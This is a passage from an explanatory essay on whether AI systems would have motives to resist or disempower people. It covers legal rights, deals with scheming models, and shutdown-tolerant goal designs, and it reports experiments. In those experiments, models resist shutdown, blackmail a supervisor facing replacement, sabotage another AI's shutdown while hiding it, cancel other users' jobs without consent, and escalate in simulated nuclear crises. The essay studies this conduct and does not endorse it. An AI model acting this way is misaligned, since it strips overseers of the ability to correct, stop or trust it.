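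Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent this growth by attaching duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. A court could fine an AI that broke these rules, since it would now have money to lose. The fine would depend on how much the violation helped the AI become ungovernable, even if the violation had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely or to keep their affairs private.

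Regulators would have to know how capable an AI was. Mohseni shows that this may be hard if people are expected to stop any AI they know to be highly capable. When highly capable AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their abilities, including the well-intentioned ones. Mohseni therefore advises against making capability the only reason to stop an AI. An AI could also obey all these rules and still take most of what people own, by selling them addictive products or talking them into bad bargains.

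### Paying an AI to reveal itself

Other proposals don't need a new legal order. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering a misaligned AI money or computing power as a third line of defence, for cases where training has failed to give it the right goals and monitoring might not catch it.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes how a company might trade with a schemer, an AI that hides its misaligned goals and secretly sabotages safety research. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it expects a stronger model to replace it soon. That model probably won't share its goals, so the early AI and the company both have a reason to stop the later one from taking over. The early AI could show that it is misaligned, report security flaws, or reveal the signals that its copies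 use to conspire. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could spend the money on anything harmless, but most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word.

How much people need to offer an AI depends on how far it trusts them. If it has a 1% chance of controlling everything and values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept 2% of all future resources as long as it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that people will keep their promise. If it puts that chance at only 20%, they have to offer more than 5%. Redwood Research warns that a very high offer might be harder to believe. An AI with a 40% chance of taking over would want more than 40% even if it trusted people completely, so this kind of deal suits weak AIs much better than strong ones.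 An AI that wanted only a modest amount would accept a smaller share, however strong it was.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that human promises are hard for an AI to believe because humans have so much control over what it can know. Humans also sometimes train AIs on invented facts, so an announcement about a deal might be invented too. And an AI that admits to being misaligned may forget the conversation while the company remembers it. Redwood Research's suggested remedies include keeping small promises now, paying at once where an AI can immediately show better behaviour, and compensating it for what it reveals during negotiations. The foundation helps too, because the AI can then rely on the trustees instead of the company that wants to replace it.

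*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes another way to pay AIs, through an "A-corp", a legal entity that AIs help to manage. Even a badly misaligned AI could do limited work for an A-corp in return for a small share of its resources, without getting wider powers.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers human credibility a more manageable problem than earlier work suggested, but it identifies other barriers. A single company has no authority to promise the resources of future generations. People can't quickly check whether an AI is keeping a promise not to attempt a takeover. If progress is very fast, there may also be little time between the first AIs worth paying and those too strong to accept what people can offer. The paper therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as buying evidence of misalignment.

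Mohseni also thinks timing matters, because an AI's bargaining power affects the terms of any mechanism meant to bind it. People would get better terms while they could still stop developing more independent AIs than after those AIs no longer needed people.

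## Which goals would remove the motive?

Trade and legal rights change how much peace is worth to an AI, but they don't change its goals. Developers might do better to build AIs whose goals make conflict unattractive. Most of the calculations so far concern an AI that always wants more of something, will do anything to get it, has no doubts about what it wants and prefers to keep running. Changing any of these features weakens the motive to restrict or kill people, but none removes it completely.

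### Goals that can be finished

A hypothetical AI has to make 1,000 paperclips by Friday and cares about nothing else, so success is worth 1 to it and anything less is worth 0. If it leaves humans in charge, it has a 99% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of being stopped by something like a power cut or its owners cancelling the job. A takeover that works 95% of the time, and otherwise ends in shutdown, is worth 0.95, so the AI does better to leave humans in charge. But if the takeover works 99.9% of the time, it is worth 0.999, and the AI does better to take over.

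An AI with a limited goal gains nothing from having more than the goal requires, but it can still gain from making success more certain. It has a motive to take over whenever a takeover is more likely to succeed than the job is under human control. That would rarely be true for an AI of moderate power, but it might be for a superintelligence. Unreliable people can also make it true for a weaker AI. If there were a 10% chance that people would cancel the job, it would succeed at most 90% of the time, so a takeover that works 95% of the time would be worth trying.

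But raising its chance of success from 99% to 99.9% gains the AI only 0.9 percentage points, so it would leave people alone if it cared enough about them to give up one percentage point. The same concern would hardly deter an AI that expected a takeover to double what it had. Limited goals and slight concern for humans therefore protect people much better together than either does alone.

Milder steps might also give the AI most of the certainty that a takeover would. If running a spare copy on a rented computer raised its chance of finishing to 99.8%, a takeover would add only 0.1 percentage points. An AI like this is more likely to escape its owners' control than to attack them.

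Many of the jobs people want done, such as keeping a company ahead of its competitors, have no end. An AI whose goal is to complete every task anyone ever gives it also has an unlimited goal, even if each task is small. Developers could limit its goal to the present task, but then, like an AI that heavily discounts the future, it would do nothing today to make next month's work easier. Even an AI with a limited goal, such as making 1,000 paperclips, might build a helper machine that never stops making them, because the AI's own goal doesn't count the surplus as a loss.

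### Rules that no gain can outweigh

An AI might instead refuse to harm or deceive people, no matter what it would gain. It wouldn't have to work out whether a takeover was likely to succeed, because it would already have ruled one out.

A large penalty doesn't remove the motive. If an AI loses a million units of utility by deceiving people, it will still deceive them to gain two million. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) traces this to the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which means that enough small gains always add up to more than any large loss. The paper proposes lexicographic preferences, under which the AI compares its options on the most important criterion first and considers the next one only to break a tie. If honesty comes first, no gain on a lower-ranked criterion can make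 up for deceiving people.

Such a strict order is awkward when outcomes are uncertain, because almost every action has some chance of hurting someone. An AI that put avoiding harm strictly first would choose a one-in-two-billion risk over a one-in-a-billion risk even if that meant abandoning its job, so it would probably do nothing useful. If the rule ignored risks below one in a million, an AI that took 100 million actions a year, each with a risk just below that limit, would cause about 100 accidents annually without breaking the rule. It could also divide a dangerous plan into steps whose individual risks were below the limit.

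The rule also has to be about what the AI itself does. Suppose an AI expects its owners to retrain it into a system that will deceive a thousand people, and it could prevent this by telling one lie. If its goal is to minimize deception, it should lie. If its rule is never to lie, it tells the truth and the retraining goes ahead. Only the second AI has lost the motive to resist, but the two would behave alike in nearly all ordinary situations, so developers could easily train the wrong one.

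Depending on its wording, a prohibition might well keep people alive and still leave them disempowered. A rule against killing permits confinement. A rule against harm might permit an AI to buy all the chip factories so that nobody could build a rival, and if letting harm happen counted as harm, the AI might have to take control to stop people from fighting wars. Developers could add a rule against gaining power over people, but winning an argument or a contract also does that to some degree, so they would have to say how much was too much.

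### Being unsure what people want

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot aims only to do what its user wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action, and it can act without consulting the user, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the user decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Say the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is:

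0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it defers to a user who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving its off-switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good, because it learns from the user's decision whether to go ahead. If the user switched it off at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational user the robot never loses by deferring, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

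People make mistakes, however. If the user makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, good actions go ahead only 60% of the time and bad ones go ahead 40% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−10) = 3.6 − 1.6 = 2

Deferring is now worth no more than acting at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a similar model, in which the user is rational with some probability and otherwise picks the worse option. Benavoli and colleagues object that real people who aren't perfectly rational make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and don't try to make things worse for themselves.

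The table shows what happens to the example as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to one who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

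In this example, the robot defers only if the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. That is sensible for a helpful assistant, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off-switch to a toddler travelling alone. But it means that the robot's safety depends on its uncertainty about what people want. As an AI gets better at predicting this, it has less reason to let people overrule it, and if its confidence is misplaced, it will bypass them when they most need to stop it.

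An AI has more reason to defer to people if they rarely make mistakes about important things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a user who lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone user. Under this formula, someone who errs 40% of the time when 10 units are at stake errs only about 1.7% of the time when 100 units are at stake. Even a fairly confident AI should defer to that person on large decisions. The formula seems right for a choice between saving a city and destroying it, if the user can tell which is which. It is less convincing for a decision about an AI's research plan, which could be both very important and very hard to understand.

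An AI can also have a reason to avoid shutdown when it knows something the user doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the user knows how good the action is. But a medical AI might have data showing that a treatment will help, while everything the doctor can see suggests harm. A perfectly rational doctor would switch the AI off, so an AI that wanted only what the doctor wanted would do better to bypass the doctor. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies how private information changes the incentive to allow shutdown, warns against being reassured by the AI's good intentions. The payoffs in such a model may not capture everything the person cares about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to raise those payoffs could still be acting against the person's wishes. The AI could explain its data, but the doctor would need some way to check the explanation.

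Benavoli and colleagues study a version of the game in which the robot learns what its user wants from a record of the user's choices. They find that when the user makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it keeps track of how uncertain it is. Standard neural networks produce a single best guess, so they don't meet this condition. Another difficulty is that developers usually collect the choices by asking people to pick the better of two answers, without letting them reply that the two can't be compared. A person forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat this inconsistency as error and become less willing to defer.

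All of this applies to an AI that already wants to serve people. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips might consult an engineer if it wasn't sure which of two designs used less steel, but it wouldn't let the engineer switch it off for the good of humanity.

### Not minding being switched off

Another approach is to make the AI neutral about shutdown, whatever its other goals are. Soares and colleagues tried to do this by making shutdown and normal operation equally valuable to the AI, but even a small improvement in its prospects makes the two unequal.

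Thornley proposes a different kind of neutrality. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a violinist probably still can't choose if the orchestra offers another $100 a year. This person has no preference between the two careers but isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would choose the orchestra for the extra $100. Thornley's AI would have the same attitude to running for different lengths of time. It would prefer 101 paperclips to 100 if it ran all week either way, and 11 to 10 if it shut down on Tuesday either way. But it would have no preference between shutting down on Tuesday and running all week, however many paperclips each produced.

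Suppose this AI could jam its shutdown button, but would make one fewer paperclip if it did. If it shuts down on Tuesday anyway, it will have made 9 paperclips instead of 10, and if it runs all week, it will have made 99 instead of 100. Jamming the button makes the full week more likely, but the AI doesn't count that as a gain. If it also rejects any option that leaves it worse off no matter how long it runs, it will leave the button alone. It still works hard, because making more paperclips is better however long it runs.

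Thornley's theorems about shutdown don't apply to this AI because they assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Their other assumptions, as Thorstad sets them out, would be harder to give up in a useful machine. These include that the agent prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, that its preferences aren't circular and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end.

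The usual objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. It might swap a full week with 100 paperclips for a Tuesday shutdown with 10, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a full week with 99, losing a paperclip overall. Omohundro's argument suggests that an AI able to rewrite itself would fill such gaps, and once it could rank every pair of outcomes, Thornley's theorems would apply to it again. But the AI could avoid the loss more simply by refusing anything worse than an option it had already turned down. That answers the objection, but it doesn't show that training would leave the gaps in place, since ordinary training rewards an AI for getting more done, and an AI that runs for longer gets more done.

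Under the proposal, an AI that won't use resources to jam its shutdown button might still remove it as a side effect. If moving to a faster computer would let the AI make more paperclips however long it ran, it would move, even if the new computer had no shutdown button. The AI would also still want steel, so people would depend on being able to stop it if it took theirs.

Benavoli and colleagues want the AI to care about the instruction itself. They show that the problem can't be solved if the user's preference about shutdown is independent of everything else and simply added to the task's value. An AI that always valued shutdown would try to shut down unasked, and one that always valued running would resist shutdown. The value of shutting down or staying on therefore has to depend on which one the user asks for. They then put obedience to this instruction first in the dictionary order,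 so that no task can outweigh it.

They concede that an AI would find this hard to learn from people's choices. Suppose developers show an AI thousands of cases in which people prefer obedience to a task worth up to 1,000. An AI that treats disobedience as infinitely bad fits them all, but so does one that gives disobedience a penalty of 2,000, and that AI will ignore the instruction when a task is worth 3,000. No finite list of cases can distinguish an infinite penalty from a large enough finite one, and a chance to control the world would be worth far more than anything on the list. The rule must also cover what the AI does before the instruction is given, because an AI could follow the rule literally while preventing anyone from giving the instruction.

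*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that feasible technical solutions would remove the danger from AIs that avoid shutdown. If developers could instil either of these sets of preferences, they would largely remove the motive to avoid shutdown, but the desire for resources would need a separate remedy.

### Wanting to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further and propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such an AI by shutting it down when it had finished. They claim three benefits. Developers could perhaps train the AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and it is easier to measure whether a program has stopped than whether it respects human values. The AI would also have no use for some dangerous instrumental goals, such as staying in existence. Finally, it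 could act as a trip wire. If its off-switch were behind defences that only a very skilled hacker could break, an AI that became skilled enough would switch itself off, and people would learn what it was capable of.

Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. If its owners shut it down 95% of the time after good work and 99% of the time after a laboratory fire, for example, it would have a reason to start a fire. A large disaster might be a more reliable way to get shut down than a small one. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. One possible reply is that any AI whose success depends on what people do has some reason to manipulate them, and that this one at least ends up switched off. The owners could also make good work the most reliable way to get shut down, since this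 AI, like the one with the Friday deadline, causes trouble only if doing so improves its chances of success.

An AI that wants to be shut down might also want to stay off. If it counted being restarted as a failure, it would have a reason to destroy its own files and any backups, and perhaps to act against the people who could rebuild it. Developers could avoid this by making it care only about the first moment of shutdown.

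Competition between copies might be a harder problem. Copies that want to be switched off disappear, while any copy that has lost this wish, by accident or because a user removed it, keeps running. An AI that wants to shut down might even build a helper without that wish, if the helper could get the AI shut down sooner.

### Can training produce such goals?

Developers can't write any of these goals directly into a language model. They have to train it on examples, documents and rewards, then see how it behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic, using older Claude models. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas that offered a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical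 option after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

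Thousands of examples of good behaviour made surprisingly little difference until they included good reasons. Conversations in which the AI gave advice were even more effective for the amount of data, although the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

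They attribute this to the older models' safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In their view, when a model was given control of tools in an unfamiliar situation, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. It misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents survived later reinforcement learning.

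The least encouraging result is that training on cases resembling the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who relied on the test would have thought the problem was solved. The model that learned from giving advice did better in the audits as well as on the test, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

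It is hard to say which kind of goal the AI had learned. A rate of 1% fits a strong dislike of harming people better than an absolute prohibition, and it would still mean about 1,000 lapses in 100,000 such situations. The AI also had fairly little to gain in the tests. An AI that won't blackmail someone to finish its task might still do so to gain lasting control.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less promising results. It describes an attempt to shape a model's behavior by training it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the two kinds of documents led to about the same scores. OpenAI and Anthropic used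 different models and documents, so neither result refutes the other, but Anthropic's method may not work everywhere.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models are harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who reads that reasoning may miss what led it to act. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity instead. Such methods are important for the goals discussed here because an AI that accepts shutdown and an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity to resist may write the same things.

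Some developers' rules now require AI models to accept shutdown. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes a draft code under which Microsoft's own models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 for six weeks of public comment and plans to use it in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide the company's models from 2027.

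It is sensible to count every violation as a failure, because the AI then gains nothing by breaking the rules to finish a task. In training, though, an AI loses its reward only for violations its trainers notice. Suppose it can finish a task 60% of the time honestly and 95% of the time by cheating. If its trainers catch 30% of the cheating, cheating earns the reward 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5% of the time, so training will favour it. They have to catch more than about 37% for honesty to earn more reward. Below that level, training could teach the AI to hide its violations, even if the rules strictly forbid them.

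According to Reuters, Microsoft's draft code also rejects the idea that models might be entitled to rights. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs rights because an AI that expects to be deleted has nothing to lose by fighting. Rights are unnecessary for that purpose if Microsoft's models don't mind being switched off. But if the training fails and a model does mind, the code gives it no peaceful way to protect what it wants.

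## What have experiments with AI models shown?

Because an AI takeover can't be staged safely, researchers put today's models in situations where the theory predicts trouble. For example, they tell a model that it is about to be switched off, make several agents share a scarce resource, or have models play hostile countries. Models often misbehave in these tests, but in the best-known shutdown test, clearer instructions removed most of the misbehaviour, which isn't what one would expect of the paperclip AI.

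The tests are mainly about motive. They provide little evidence about whether an AI would benefit from resisting, because the models had almost nothing to gain by it, and only one test involved anything that could kill a person.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

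Then the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that even these instructions were unclear. When they explained to three leading models that complying meant continuing to request problems, the models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when the researchers said they were shutting each one down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable model. An AI that wanted to survive, or had a goal its successor might not share, should have resisted harder when given that reason.

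The results are relevant to the theory even if the models were only finishing an assigned task, because Russell's coffee robot also disables its off-switch in order to finish the task it was given.

Clearer instructions would give the coffee robot no reason to stop, because it cares only about coffee. They would change the behaviour of an assistant that didn't know which of two conflicting instructions came first. GPT-5 and o3 behaved like the assistant, and Grok 4 eventually did too, but an off-switch is unreliable if it works only when people find the right words.

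Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, that this was one study of one task, and that a single model accounted for most of the resistance. The last point is true only of the runs with clear instructions. Without them, three models resisted about nine times in ten. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported that an AI controlling a physical robot had resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

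### Doubts about who is asking

An agent might also keep working because it doubts that a shutdown request is genuine. Attackers can hide false commands in the files an agent reads, and the agent should ignore them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models a way to check a digital signature on each shutdown request.

Researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then asked a model to respond. The 150 recordings came from 50 tasks in each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from 50 real sessions between developers and coding agents in the SWE-chat collection. Seven models were tested with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model failed if it refused to stop, postponed stopping or tried to continue the task.

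The failure rate was highest on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6%, compared with 1.4% for the real developers' sessions and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. In a smaller set of runs on the two benchmarks, the models had no way to check the request. The researchers also hid false shutdown requests in the data for some Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. In those tasks, the right response was to keep working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results.

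| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, without a check | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 looks like one of the more defiant models without the check, but it always stopped when the check was available. Its earlier failures to stop were probably mostly due to suspicion, which also fits its record of stopping for only one false request. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, nearly always obeyed its operators but also stopped for most of the impostors, so anyone who could insert a sentence into its files could disrupt its work.

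Suspicion doesn't explain every failure to stop. Going by the published rates, models carried on after the check had confirmed the request in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, or about one in 200. Some of these were slips, since in 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Others were deliberate, as when Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it, explaining that it had finished the repair but not yet submitted it. When it was asked to stop in another case because it had used 95% of its budget, it decided to quickly apply its repair before the budget ran out.

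The models' stated reasons mostly concern the task or the source of the request. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of failures came with a complaint that the request looked suspicious, and 22% with a statement that the task came first. None of the published categories covers wanting to stay in existence, though a few such answers could be labelled "other". About half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified came with no reason. A model's stated reason also may not be what led to its behaviour.

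The timing of the failures is some further evidence that the AIs wanted to finish their jobs rather than survive, since only the first aim would give an AI more reason to resist when it was nearly done. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for the earliest requests to 1.2% for the latest. But on Terminal-Bench 2 the rate peaked in the middle and then fell, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

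Biyani and colleagues note that their method only tests what a model does after a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. They also note that every goal in the tests came from the prompt. A model that had acquired a misaligned goal in training might resist much harder for that goal than it would to finish a repair it was assigned.

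### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 leading models under pressure, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to heise online's *Study: Large AI models resort to blackmail under "stress"*. In the best-known scenario, a Claude model inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

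The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Anthropic reported that either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour. This only partly fits the theory. If the goals don't conflict, a threat of replacement should matter much less, unless the model also values its own survival or expects its successor to do the job worse.

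*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to descriptions of AI, includes in its materials Anthropic's summary of a test of AI models. Models from every major developer in the test showed some willingness to blackmail people or spy on their employer and, in extreme scenarios, to act in ways that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

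These results are harder to explain away than Palisade's, because nobody's instructions could plausibly be read as asking for blackmail. But an inbox containing little besides an affair and a deadline strongly suggests it. Kutasov and colleagues, who later used training to make blackmail much rarer, thought their older models treated such tests as the opening of a dramatic story. A model that behaves like a villain in a story could still do harm with real emails, but its behaviour might depend more on the setting than on any lasting wish to avoid replacement.

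The lethal scenarios are the only evidence here about killing, and they fit only one motive for it, removing a person who stands in the way. Models that would let an executive die to avoid being replaced might have no reason to harm anyone else. Anthropic also notes in its summary that the blackmail scenarios involved an imminent threat, and that models might behave differently towards people who could become a threat later. Bostrom's argument is mostly about such future threats, as is Soares's argument about people who could build a second superintelligence.

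### Protecting a partner and attacking a rival

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford assigned AI agents to monitor another AI and shut it down if necessary. In 38.3% of cases the agents tried to prevent the shutdown, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026). An agent that saw the other AI as a competitor should have been willing to let it be shut down. Thilo Hagendorff, who led the Stuttgart team, discussed the results in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (October 2026).

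Some agents gave ethical reasons for sabotaging another system's shutdown or referred to a right of self-defence. One said the shutdown would be like murder if it destroyed the system's memory or identity. Some also discussed how to hide the sabotage from people. Sabotage attempts were more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final.

*KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), an article in ZUERST!, reports that the agents had no unfinished task to protect. If so, the rival explanation for Palisade's results doesn't apply here, but ZUERST! is a partisan magazine and a weak source for such an important detail. The article also reports that an explicit ban on interfering reduced the sabotage without ending it, and that agents interfered less when the researchers presented the shutdown as routine.

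The researchers think the agents reproduced patterns of behaviour and argument from their training data, and don't think they are conscious. If so, the motive differs from any in the theory, because the agents weren't protecting themselves or a job and may have been applying a human rule against killing to software. The behaviour would still be a problem for anyone relying on one AI to supervise another. It also makes Salib and Goldstein's assumption that AIs could act together as a single player look more realistic, because these agents took a partner's side without a shared plan or promise of reward.

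Finality had the opposite effect in DeepMind's test, where models complied when told that people would wipe and replace them. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two tests differ in several ways. Models may have learned to accept their own shutdown, which developers test for, but have had less training about the shutdown of others.

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave three agents access to the same computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that they began fighting within four hours of noticing one another. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged the others' work with increasing aggression while protecting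 their own. Slashdot's *AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other* quotes Anthropic as finding this pattern in every model it tested.

Some conflict was unavoidable because the three tasks were incompatible. But the agents also assumed that the others were hostile, which was avoidable and mistaken, since each agent was only doing its job. In the assurance game described earlier, a player should attack if it puts the chance of being attacked above one-third. Agents that are too quick to assume others are hostile would therefore attack when peace was possible. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether the agents would be as suspicious of a person who kept undoing their work.

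Together, the two experiments fit the idea that AIs compete when their tasks conflict, not simply because they are different AIs. If that also holds for stronger systems, people can't assume that AIs will keep one another in check or that they will always be allies of one another.

### Sharing a scarce resource

The argument about resources predicts that an agent will take what it needs from others unless something stops it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something close to this prediction, using agents that each worked for a different user and had to share a limited supply. The study covers five models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each scenario for each arrangement of agents.

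In one set of 25 scenarios, four to 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs to run overnight. Together, the jobs needed more computing than the shared budget allowed. The agents could talk to one another, and each could cancel or shrink anyone's jobs. The table shows what share of the best achievable value two of the models produced.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
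| One agent working for all the users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to communicate | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, unable to communicate | 7% | 2% |

The GPT and Qwen agents took resources from other users by cancelling or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. These figures depend on Sonnet 5's judgement of whether there had been consent. All the models faced the same scarcity, so the differences between them must come from their training or design rather than from the incentive to take resources.

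The group generally scored higher in runs where some members took from others than in runs of the same scenario where none did, perhaps because the taking moved the budget to more valuable jobs.

A bigger problem in large teams was that most agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with a leader beat the single agent when there were four or eight users.

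Agents were also sometimes too reluctant to take things from others. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, an agent could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving a routine appointment. When Opus 5's agents failed, they usually booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Clear instructions about booking raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, though an AI that cared only about its own patient probably wouldn't have needed them.

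Paliskara and colleagues found little sign of a general drive to accumulate resources. But each of their agents had a limited task, which was to get computing time or an appointment for one user. An agent with 12 jobs to run has no use for a thousand times the budget, whereas the argument is about an AI whose goal has no natural end.

### Playing at nuclear war

The bargaining model assumes that two sides who would both lose by fighting will look for a deal. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence. They used nuclear weapons with little sign of the taboo that restrains human leaders, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

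Threats more often led the models to escalate than to comply. Conflict also sped up when each side found the other's threats credible, whereas theories of deterrence usually expect credible threats to make each side more cautious. If models behaved this way in a dispute with people over an off-switch, a credible human threat to use it might lead them to escalate, as in Schelling's spiral of fear.

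But these models were playing human leaders, and they had learned how leaders behave from human writing about strategy, which describes many more crises than quiet concessions. The models also had nothing to lose themselves if a simulated city was destroyed. The results are better evidence of what models might advise a government to do than of what an AI would do for its own goals. They do suggest that we shouldn't expect a model to find a peaceful bargain just because it is intelligent enough to calculate one.

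### An assistant that read about its own shutdown

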